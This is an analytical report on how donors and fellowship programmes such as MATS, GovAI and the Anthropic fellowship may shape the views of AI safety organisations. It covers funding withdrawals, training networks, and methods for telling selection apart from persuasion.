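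Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that donors influence analysts mainly through what the two call perspective filtering. Donors rarely make analysts change their conclusions, but they largely decide which analysts have jobs. Those analysts may believe everything they write. Donors can also prevent a question from being answered. Historians have found that NATO administrators in the 1980s agreed to stall funding for research on nuclear winter, the climate catastrophe that some scientists predicted would follow a nuclear war, while the science was still unsettled.

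Thirteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees by asking others for names, which can lead from one discontented person to the next, and they did not claim that the sample was representative. They did not interview analysts without such funding for comparison, so some of the self-censorship may come from bosses, colleagues or professional habits. They did not compare what analysts with different funding published. They present the study as support for a plausible hypothesis, not as proof. They also had a position on the matter, since Pelopidas directs a research programme that refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, according to the biographical note in their *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*. Researchers who studied the same kind of funding for Responsible Statecraft (2021) admitted that they did not know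 how the money had influenced the think tanks' work.

The findings apply only partly to AI safety. A weapons contractor earns money from the policies its grantees discuss, whereas Coefficient Giving has no product to sell. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic did, however, give the field's main donor an interest in one company before he moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. Egeland and Pelopidas also left out donors who want nuclear disarmament, the closest match to a philanthropist with a cause. On the other hand, Lockheed Martin, the most widespread corporate donor in their sample, funded only 14 of the 45 think tanks, and nothing suggests that it supplied most of the field's money. One analyst complained that all the funders on his or her topic held broadly the same view, a situation that a single funder could create in AI safety.

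### The end of the FTX Future Fund

If grantees have been holding back to please a funder, they lose one reason to do so when its money stops. Two withdrawals of funding therefore look like natural tests of whether grantees were holding back.

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and it closed in November when FTX collapsed. By then it had made grants worth about $100 million across all its causes, which included AI safety, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

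Some grantees lost promised money, and others feared they would have to return money they had already received. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave his doctoral programme at Cambridge when his funding fell through, according to a press item based on Reuters reporting and reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but it was cutting back too. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, Karnofsky (2022) announced that it was pausing most new grants aimed at the long-term future, including those for AI safety. It would honour existing commitments and consider Future Fund grantees who worked in its own focus areas. A few days later, it invited those grantees to apply in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. People who had already received their FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy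 warned that it expected to raise its standard for grants and might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants.

Five months later someone asked under the call how many grants it had led to, and no answer appears there. Open Philanthropy did report spending $753,162 on career transitions for individual grantees. It listed grants to organisations separately, so this figure is a poor guide to how much of the lost money Open Philanthropy replaced. The spending does suggest that other people besides Kettnaker had to change plans. Nobody seems to have published a full list of the projects that ended.

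There is no systematic record of what the grantees believed before and after. One forum commenter described discouraging people from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and then sharply revising that view after 2022. Moskovitz wrote that he became "quite fixated" on the need for several large funders after FTX collapsed. Both views were about funding, not about what makes AI dangerous or what governments should do about it.

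Even perfect records might have shown little. The fund existed for only nine months, a short time for a donor to change anyone's beliefs. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was on its team, so grantees who moved to Open Philanthropy were still funded from within that movement. They also depended more on Open Philanthropy after November 2022, which gave anyone who had been careful not to offend it more reason to be careful.

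### The Good Ventures withdrawals of 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it had decided to stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". It said that these made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area, and that the decision was no reflection on the value of the work. Pollock complained that the announcement contained almost nothing of substance. Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes in it, so grantees and forum users pieced together a list.

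Some of the money had gone to animal welfare, which is outside AI safety but shows how lost funding was replaced. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, a forum thread from later that year, described the losses at Rethink Priorities, a research group. Habryka (2024) reported in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next twelve months and had about $200,000 in the bank. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) lists a replacement grant from Tallinn.

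| Work affected | Who replaced the money | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Insect, shrimp and wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund, for insects only, through 2026 | Other projects had no secure funding in late 2024 |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Some donors, without long-term commitments | Good Ventures became open to funding it again in October 2025 |
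| Lightcone Infrastructure | Tallinn gave $513,500 through SFF in 2024; later mostly individual donors | LessWrong and Lighthaven stayed open |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Not known | Good Ventures agreed to consider more of it, case by case, in October 2025 |

Lightcone survived the departure of its largest funder. By its own account, donations covered its net spending of about $3.1 million in 2025. But it could ask thousands of regular readers for money, an unusually large and loyal audience that a small policy institute could not count on. Lightspeed Grants did end, though Habryka attributes that to an earlier cut. The replacement donors also have preferences. In another podcast, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka calls SFF "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows.

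Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments under Berger's post. He wrote that every grant took energy and attention as well as money, and that he no longer wanted to spend them on work he was not convinced by. Outsiders also held him responsible for whatever his grantees did later. In 2019 he funded a San Francisco group that later backed a controversial district attorney. Many locals blamed him for supporting the man, though he had funded the group for unrelated work and had not voted for him. Moskovitz objected to readers who reduced these reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

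His account of digital minds shows how a funder can influence which topics researchers study without influencing their conclusions. He stopped paying for this research because he thought that funding it would encourage the public to see AI safety as a worry about conscious machines, but he did not reject any of its findings. He also said that digital minds deserved moral concern and that he hoped another donor would pay for the work.

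Habryka argued that the policy was closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than to a shorter list of priorities, and that it would scare people away from thinking carefully about awkward subjects. Moskovitz replied that, judging by Habryka's description of how people felt, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. The concession is notable coming from a donor, but it adds little independent evidence that the effect was real, because Moskovitz relied on the account of a critic who had just lost his funding.

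Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that the decision was Good Ventures' own and that his staff would face "somewhat more constraints". He also invited other donors to take over some of the abandoned work.

The argument over right-of-centre groups matters more to the official. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy avoided funding anything in American politics that looked right-wing. Someone with apparent authority replied "This is false" without giving evidence. Another commenter pointed to three grants for immigration policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a 2021 grant for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union. None of these grants was for AI policy, and the only one with a date was made well before the 2024 cuts. Open Philanthropy said in an October 2025 update that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range"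 of right-of-centre AI policy work, which suggests that Good Ventures had been declining some until then. People's politics often affect how much regulation they want, so a funder that screens policy groups by political leaning will also change the mix of conclusions that reaches an official, even if it never comments on a draft.

None of the affected grantees seems to have announced a new view of AI risk or AI policy after losing the money. Habryka wrote during the argument that the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". His organisation had received millions of dollars from them, so the grants had evidently not made him agree with them. The thread doesn't show whether he would have been so blunt with a renewal pending.

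The clearest change of position came from the funder. Two years after the cuts, Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a new platform on which donors pay for projects that independent evaluators recommend. He tentatively listed Moskovitz as giving about $5 million to the first round. Moskovitz still controls where his own share goes, but no donor can veto another's grants. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Habryka, both prominent in the community that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

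### What a proper before-and-after comparison would need

To find out whether losing a funder changes beliefs, a researcher would have to put the same questions to the same people before and after the loss. One might be whether governments should require outside testing of AI models before release. The researcher would also need similar groups that kept their funding, because opinions across the field may be moving for other reasons. Let L₁ and L₂ be the share of people who favour the rule, before and after, in groups that lost the funder, and K₁ and K₂ the same shares in groups that kept it. The estimated effect of the loss is

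(L₂ − L₁) − (K₂ − K₁).

Suppose support falls from 80% to 65% in groups that lost funding, and from 80% to 75% in the others. The estimated effect of losing funding is −15 − (−5) = −10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if support would have changed by the same amount in both sets of groups had none lost funding.

The researcher must also follow people who leave. Suppose an organisation has 40 staff, 32 of whom support the rule. If it loses its grant and lays off ten of those supporters, support among the remaining staff falls from 80% to 73%, although nobody has changed their mind.

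A researcher could usefully survey people anonymously, as well as read what they publish, before and after the funder leaves. If their public statements change but their anonymous answers stay the same, they had probably been holding back their views. If the anonymous answers change too, the funder may have influenced what people thought, or they may be adjusting to a new donor. To tell which, the researcher would need to include some groups that found no replacement, or whose new funder had different priorities.

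The FTX collapse cut off grantees' funding for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about AI. But groups without FTX money make a poor comparison, because Open Philanthropy paused most of its own grants in the same area that month. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that month, which made millions of people think about AI. In a 2024 appeal, Habryka credits ChatGPT and two widely read articles by Yudkowsky with much of a 2023 peak in LessWrong's traffic, and says that the FTX collapse reduced activity across effective altruism. Anyone who compared opinions in 2021 and 2023 would have trouble separating the effect of the lost funding from that of ChatGPT.

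The Good Ventures cuts fail to meet other requirements. Good Ventures chose which groups to cut based on their topics, their associations and perhaps their politics, so those groups already differed from the ones it kept. Any disagreement between the two sets today may only reflect that choice. The start date is also unclear, since Lightcone received its exit grant in 2023, a year before the announcement. Good Ventures was also rethinking its giving more generally at the time. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction as it approached the level of spending its founders had planned. Part of the policy lasted only until October 2025. The affected groups also worked on subjects as different as shrimp welfare and AI safety, so a comparison of views on AI policy would cover only some of them.

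Neither case has a baseline record of what the grantees thought while they still had the money. Coefficient Giving could create one for future cuts by paying an outside researcher to survey its grantees and rejected applicants anonymously every year. It would have to promise never to see the individual answers, or grantees would have the same reason to hold back in the survey as they do elsewhere.

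## Tracing the ties that training programmes create

Fellowships create ties between people that last when they change jobs, whereas a grant ties an organisation to its funder only while the money lasts. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying one of the ten groups that wrote to the official, that group's researchers would still know the mentors who trained them and the people they shared an office with. These ties are harder to trace than grants because nobody publishes a list of who knows whom, but programme pages, alumni profiles and a survey of MATS alumni show some of them.

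### How a fellowship connects people

At MATS, the first tie, between fellow and mentor, forms before the fellowship begins. Applicants choose among research streams, each led by mentors who share an agenda. Mentors often interview and test applicants before ranking the ones they want, and MATS makes offers by matching those rankings with the applicants' own. Because they selected each other, a fellow and mentor probably agree about which problems are worth studying before they start working together.

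Fellows then work side by side for about three months. MATS provides housing, lunch and dinner as well as desks, so fellows see a lot of each other outside work too. Mentors introduce them to other researchers. Dan Valentine, who now works at Anthropic, says in MATS's alumni statements that his mentor introduced him to many people, some of whom became collaborators. When the fellowship ends, the mentor can write a reference, which probably matters more in a small field where the employer may know the mentor.

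A few years later, some alumni are selecting newcomers themselves. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS fellows. Joseph Bloom leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Someone in his position can hire later fellows and may know their mentors. How often alumni hire one another is unknown. But if the official's technical advisers came through MATS, their check of the ten letters would be less independent than she might expect.

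The alumni statements also show how one mentor can connect organisations that look unrelated. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who was previously at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentored four of the 13 people featured. One was Panickssery. Another, Johannes Treutlein, wrote a paper with Hubinger and now also works at Anthropic. The other two were Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, an organisation that studies how AI systems develop during training. An official with letters from all four would see three employers and might never learn that the writers shared a mentor. The four work on quite different problems, so sharing a mentor did not give them the same research agenda. Because MATS picked the 13, we can't tell from them what share of all fellows Hubinger mentored.

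To trace these ties among the ten groups, the official could reuse the table of recipients and funders, with the letters' authors as rows and their programmes, cohorts and mentors as columns. Having attended the same programme is weak evidence that two people know each other. MATS numbered its autumn 2026 cohort 11. If all eleven cohorts were the same size, two alumni picked at random would have a one in eleven chance of having attended together. The true chance is somewhat higher because recent cohorts are larger, but most pairs of alumni were never in the same cohort. A shared cohort or mentor is much better evidence than a shared programme.

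### MATS in detail

The winter 2027 programme runs for twelve weeks from 19 January. It pays fellows $19,200 and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows also get up to $8,000 a month for computing on the non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 on the technical ones, according to MATS.

MATS has seven tracks. The empirical track covers machine-learning experiments, and the theory track covers the mathematics and philosophy of agents. Four others cover policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, systems security, and biosecurity. The founding and field-building track is for people who want to start or run AI safety organisations, and its mentors are founders, chief executives and programme directors from the field. MATS introduced this track and the biosecurity track in autumn 2026.

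That track could make it harder to count independent opinions. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have already co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 of 446 alumni. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* names Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs, besides Apollo and Timaeus. Each new organisation could write its own letter to the official, although its founders may have met in the same office and taken advice from the heads of other groups on her list.

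MATS has grown quickly. In an appeal for donations to MATS, Ryan Kidd said it took 100 fellows twice a year and planned to take 120 in each of its winter and summer 2026 programmes, as well as running an autumn programme. Longterm Wiki lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026. About 2,200 people had applied. With so many mentors, no single one can have taught much of the cohort.

MATS's plans imply at least 240 fellows in 2026, but its published totals rose by only about 180, from 446 before that year's programmes to about 630. The winter cohort may have been smaller than planned, or the newer total may leave out some fellows who had not finished. MATS probably trained at least 180 people in 2026. There is no similar estimate for the whole field.

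By November 2026, MATS was reporting that 75% of the people who attended before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd had given a figure of 80% for those who attended before 2025. The drop could have happened without anyone leaving the field, because recent fellows have had less time to find a job. If about 200 of the 446 alumni attended in 2025, and 80% of the earlier ones still work in the field, then an overall figure of 75% means that about 69% of the 2025 fellows work in it. The alumni work for AI companies, non-profits, universities and the British government.

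Former staff also move to other organisations. Kidd says some went on to relaunch the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and to manage Anthropic's partnerships with outside safety researchers. Two programmes can therefore have ties even if no fellow attends both.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, tallies the ways respondents thought the programme had helped them.

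| What alumni credited | Times named |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analysis's table shows that skill was the benefit alumni mentioned most often, but its written summary says that they mostly mentioned contacts and a stronger résumé, and skill less often. The summary is right only if résumé, contacts and references are counted together, which gives 75 of the 126 mentions. Some people named more than one benefit, so those 75 mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people.

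Replying was voluntary, and roughly 28% of alumni (123 people) did so. Those who had done well or stayed in touch were probably more likely to reply. Of the 106 respondents included in the analysis by cohort, about 101 worked at AI safety organisations. If the other 340 alumni had all left the field, the true share would be 23%, and if they had all stayed it would be 99%. MATS's figure of 75% is well within that range, so the survey is not evidence for or against it. The survey is more useful as a sign that alumni value the contacts and references, though they cannot know how their careers would have gone without MATS.

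### A governance fellowship and a company fellowship

GovAI runs a fellowship of about the same length in London, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, which gives fellows more freedom than MATS does. They spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose their own topic with advice from a supervisor on GovAI's staff or in its network. They meet others through weekly seminars, sessions with experts and social events. GovAI also encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts.

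GovAI chooses fellows through a written application, a reasoning test, a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. It looks for even-handed research and openness to feedback, but also for a serious interest in a career that contributes to AI governance. Its alumni have gone to the American, British and European Union governments, AI companies, think tanks and universities. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a separate track suited to people heading for jobs in operations, communications or policy engagement, some of whom may later write letters to officials.

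Anthropic said at launch that its fellowship would begin as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now runs several cohorts a year. Fellows work on a project that fits Anthropic's research priorities, usually with outside tools such as openly available models, and aim to publish the result. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the terms. The programme starting in January 2027 adds a track in economics and policy to the technical ones, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

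| | MATS | GovAI research track | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Place | Berkeley or London | London | Berkeley or London |
| Pay | $1,600 a week, plus housing and meals | £1,000 a week, plus travel and weekday lunches | $3,850 a week, or £2,310 in Britain |
| Research topic | Within a mentor's agenda | Fellow's choice, with advice | Within the company's priorities |
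| What alumni do | 75% of those from before 2026 work in the field | Government, AI companies, think tanks, universities | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

A fellowship at Anthropic is partly a trial for a job there. The company looks for applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and would be interested in a full-time role, and it reports that more than a third of past fellows have joined it to work on safety. These fellows form ties to a company that the testing rule would regulate. The programme also overlaps with MATS, as fellows from both worked on a study of whether AI agents could find and exploit flaws in blockchain contracts.

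### Who moves from one programme to another

Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes that can lead directly to a job. MATS and GovAI supplied the most, with 218 and 118. The others were:

- ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge
- Pivotal, a research fellowship in London
- Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe
- Apart, which runs research sprints and a fellowship for people who do well in them
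- PIBBSS, which brings ideas from biology and the social sciences to AI safety
- Tarbell, which trains journalists
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. Nearly four in five had done no other fellowship, which limits how far a shared series of programmes can explain what they believe. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes people with and without another fellowship listed. One fellow had worked at a foreign ministry and then completed a GovAI fellowship. Another, Michael Endrias, is a law student whose listed experience is in privacy and technology policy, including time at the US Senate.

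People tend to do some fellowships earlier than others. About 20% of ERA's fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 10% had done one before. At MATS, 7% did one afterwards and 15% had done one before. These figures understate how many people will eventually do a second fellowship, because some were still on their first. People who do a second fellowship may still be making progress, since changing careers may take six months of funding and mentoring instead of three.

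Clay also counted how many people had gone directly from one programme to another, in either direction. The ten strongest links he found include three programmes outside the nine: SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which offer part-time research projects, and ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering.

| Programmes | Links | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 | Technical |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 | Governance |
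| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 | Technical |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 | Governance |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 | Technical |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 | Governance |
| MATS and ERA | 6 | Crossing |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 | Technical |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 | Governance |
| MATS and Talos | 4 | Crossing |

The table treats MATS as a technical programme and ERA as a governance programme. On that basis, 34 of the 77 links join technical programmes, 33 join governance programmes and 10 (13%) cross between the two.

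To see whether 13% is low, imagine cutting every link in half and joining the loose ends at random. There are 154 ends. The technical side has 78 of them, two for each of its 34 links and one for each of the 10 that cross, and the governance side has 76. The expected share of crossing links is

2 × (78/154) × (76/154) ≈ 0.50,

or about 38 of the 77. The actual number is roughly a quarter of that.

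ERA also takes technical researchers, so it may be better to count it as mixed. Without its 19 links, the table has 34 technical links, 20 governance links and 4 that cross between the two. If all of ERA's links joined two people in the same kind of work, 4 of the 77 links would cross, or 5%. If none did, 23 would cross, or 30%, which is still well below what random joining would produce.

Programme size does not explain the gap. GovAI has 11 links with ERA for every 100 of its alumni in the data, while MATS has about 3. With Talos, GovAI has 6 per 100 and MATS has 2. MATS and GovAI are the two largest of the nine programmes, yet the link between them is too weak to make the list, so its strength is at most four. This may be partly because both take fairly experienced people and their winter 2027 programmes run in almost exactly the same weeks.

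Some of the links may be counted twice, because someone on two programmes' lists may have been counted once from each. GovAI's four links add up to 33, but only 24 of its alumni had done another fellowship. That gap could also arise if a few people did three or more fellowships, or if Clay's list of GovAI alumni is missing some who appear on another programme's list. The technical links could not have been counted twice, since each involves a programme outside the nine. If all the others were, there would be about 17 governance links and 5 crossing links, and the crossing share would fall from 13% to 9%.

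A bigger problem is that a list of the ten strongest links leaves out all the weak ones. Ten more crossing pairs with three links each would raise the crossing total from 10 to 40. Clay's full dataset, which he shares on request, could settle this.

Career data from sites such as LinkedIn is also incomplete, because people leave out short or part-time programmes, forget to update their profiles or have no profile. Clay's 218 MATS profiles cover about half of the 446 alumni that MATS reported at the end of 2025, and the other half may have had different careers. He used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and describes the results as a rough guide. His estimate that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams is similarly rough.

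Profiles also do not record who became friends. MATS has both policy and technical fellows, who share an office and meals, so ties between subcommunities may form there without anyone moving to another programme. The people who went between MATS and ERA or Talos may have been policy fellows, in which case even fewer of the links in the table connect different subcommunities.

I think the evidence modestly favours the view that training ties people together more within subcommunities than across them. So three governance groups whose authors all trained at GovAI are more likely to have learned their arguments from the same people than a governance group and a technical group are. If training were the only tie, the official could learn more from agreement between a governance letter and a technical letter than from agreement between two governance letters.

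### Where the money and the training meet

Shared funding also connects technical and governance programmes. Open Philanthropy funded both MATS and GovAI.

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS grew quickly. Its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4 million in June 2024 for two rounds of the programme. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.3 million so that fellows from one winter cohort could extend their projects, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*.

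Open Philanthropy reportedly awarded MATS a much larger grant, $23.6 million, in May 2025. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $11,823,980 from the funder that July, almost exactly half the reported award. The grant may have been payable in two instalments, though the list does not show this. The July payment, another in September and two from Good Ventures in May brought MATS's 2025 total from this one source to at least $20.0 million.

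Other gifts to MATS were far smaller. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk, gave $450,000 in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $290,000 that year. In March 2026 OpenAI, whose staff also mentor MATS fellows, gave product access that MATS valued at $120,000.

Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, $20.0 million would pay for about 490 more fellows. The average cost per fellow is probably higher because it includes offices and permanent staff. Even so, a funder that gives this much has a large say in how many people enter the field through MATS, although mentors choose the fellows.

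GovAI received four grants totalling $7.2 million between February and June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* and Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Only $441,613 of that was specifically for building the field. The rest was general support, which pays for GovAI's researchers as well as its fellows.

Good Ventures also lists $1.7 million for a PIBBSS summer fellowship and smaller grants for fellowships at the University of Chicago and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. ML4Good received about $955,000 for introductory training camps. The largest training grant on these lists was $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, whose courses people often take before applying for a fellowship.

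MATS, GovAI and PIBBSS account for about 55% of the fellows in Clay's data. This is only a rough guide to how many fellows the three programmes' shared funder helped to train, because some attended before the 2025 grants and the funder may also have supported other programmes on his list. A technical researcher from MATS and a policy researcher from GovAI may have trained with the same donor's money even if they had different mentors and never met.

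Anthropic's fellows are an exception because the company pays for their training. If the official received a message from one of them, she would not need to worry much about Coefficient Giving's influence on that training, but she should ask whether the writer now works for Anthropic or hopes to.

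## Telling selection from persuasion in training

Suppose the official surveys MATS alumni and finds that 80% of them want outside testing of AI models before release, compared with 50% of machine-learning researchers in general. She could not conclude that MATS had persuaded anyone, because people who already worried about AI were more likely to apply, and mentors may have preferred them to other applicants.

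There is some evidence about what MATS fellows believed before they arrived, but almost none about whether their views then changed more than those of similar people who did not attend.

### What applicants believed before training

*MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026) analyses about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 programme. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website, but whoever wrote it had applicants' records and was advising on the next round of admissions. One of its 31 parts, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, looks at applicants' views on risk.

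Applicants ranked AI risks on the application form, and each got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted. The table divides applicants into fifths by score and shows the share of each fifth that at least one mentor ranked.

| Fifth of applicants | Number | Mean score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
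| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The mean score for the whole pool is about 68.6. To estimate the mean among the people mentors ranked, multiply each fifth's size by its rate. That gives about 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 people, or 188 in all. Weighting the mean scores by the unrounded numbers gives

(17.1 × 40.5 + 23.2 × 57.9 + 37.0 × 69.7 + 47.1 × 81.2 + 63.9 × 94.8) / 188.3 ≈ 77.0.

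The people mentors ranked were therefore about 8.4 points closer to the reference order than the pool before any of them started at MATS. An evaluator who tested fellows only at the end and compared them with the pool would credit those points to MATS. The estimate treats ranked applicants as typical of their fifth, so the real gap may be slightly different. Ranking also did not guarantee a place, since MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

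The gap could exist even if mentors did not prefer people who agree with them. Applicants with more research experience may be better at the work and also know the field's usual arguments, which would help them match the reference order. Others may have prepared well. MATS advises applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", so anyone who reads the advice has a reason to give the answers they think MATS wants. Many low scorers never reached a mentor, because an automated screen and then a skills score removed them.

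Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal for working out whether MATS turns away dissenters, but hardly at all for working out whether it changes minds. If skill and those views go together, even fellows chosen purely for skill would have arrived with different views from the rest of the applicant pool.

The link between score and ranking is somewhat weaker at the last stage, where mentors choose. In the full pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among the 791 applicants for experimental research who reached the last stage, the figure is 61%. The analysis's conclusion that most of the effect comes from earlier screening seems too strong, because the margins of error for the two figures overlap and the second figure leaves out applicants interested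 only in other kinds of work.

*Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* gives a better reason to doubt that mentors select for views. It tests what the risk score adds once the skills score is known. Using both scores raises the 50-to-100 measure from about 68% to about 71%, but the margin of error includes no improvement, so mentors could be choosing mostly on skill.

References predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant better than most other signs did. According to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. The rest include 412 people with no reference on record, almost none of whom were ranked. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, still less than half the rate for applicants with a referee in the field. Such a referee may show that an applicant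 has done good work in the field, or that the applicant knows people the mentors know. The data don't show which. Applicants who had taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity were hardly more likely to be ranked, which counts against the idea that mentors just favour insiders.

The write-up contains mistakes, such as saying that references from government count against applicants when its own table shows the opposite. But the figures used here agree to within one applicant, as the fifths imply 188 ranked applicants and the table of references gives 189.

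All of this concerns selection among people who had already chosen to apply. The gap between applicants and the wider profession is probably larger, but nobody has measured it. The gap within the applicant pool may also grow. The analysis recommends keeping the risk question and mentions a memo arguing that MATS should filter harder for commitment to AI safety. If MATS does both, future alumni may agree with one another more than past alumni do, even if the training persuades nobody.

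### An audit of 17 programmes

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) reviewed what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, the Anthropic fellowship and AI Safety Camp, publish about their own results. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. None had published a comparison with people who did not attend or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking their own participants.

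MATS was among the more open programmes. Thomas-Walters points to its survey of alumni, in which 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this keen would probably have entered the field anyway, so what MATS reports as its achievements may reflect whom it selects.

The 30% supports her less than it first appears to. Someone might offer to work unpaid because they expect to learn a lot. Alumni were also answering about a choice they never faced, and 46% of those surveyed replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others would have come unpaid, to 68%, if all of them would have. The figure also measures motivation, and a fellow who would have come unpaid could still have changed their mind about which risks matter.

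Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim only at people who would otherwise never have been hired. He cited a survey in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes a comparison easier, because a researcher can look up how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

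Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. The audit covers only what programmes have published, so their funder may know more. The unpublished investigations are little help to an official, who has to take the funder's word for what they found.

Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and admit one cohort partly by lottery. Kidd thought the experiment would not be worthwhile. He believes AI may match human abilities within a few years, so "every MATS cohort counts", and choosing slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers, and MATS cannot make them accept fellows they do not want. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

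These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters had not proposed one. As she pointed out, her design uses past decisions, so no mentor would have to take an unwanted fellow and no cohort would suffer. Kidd's point about delay is weaker for beliefs than for careers, because a researcher can ask fellows what they believe on the last day of the programme.

The audit has already led ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

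### What happened when researchers did compare

Researchers in other fields have tested whether training changes beliefs. The closest match is a study of Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas of the United States for two years. Critics suspect it of spreading a particular view of school reform, much as the official might suspect a fellowship of spreading a view of AI policy.

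*When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) relies on how Teach For America admits people. Finalists get a score, and most of those above a cutoff receive an offer. Applicants don't know the cutoff, so those just above it should be much like those just below. Mo and Conn emailed 91,752 finalists from 2007 to 2013, and 19,332 completed the survey.

Some people above the cutoff did not become teachers, and some below it did. Those just above were only 30 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below, so the researchers had to divide the difference in beliefs at the cutoff by 0.30. For example, if 53% of those just above agree with a statement and 50% of those just below do, the estimated effect of taking part is 3/0.30, or 10 percentage points.

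Teach for America changed some of its participants' beliefs but not others, according to *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education*, by Conn, Lovison and Mo in Education Next. Participants were about 10 points more likely than non-participants to reject the claim that poor families value education less. The two groups did not differ in their views on teachers' unions and performance pay. Participants were 12 points less likely to support expanding charter schools, the opposite of what one might guess from the well-known charter networks that alumni have founded.

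The study had no record of people's beliefs before they applied, so it relies on the assumption that applicants on either side of the cutoff were alike. Participants were also more likely than rejected applicants to finish the survey (27% against 18%). If the rejected applicants who replied were unusually fond of the organisation or unusually bitter, the estimates could be off in either direction.

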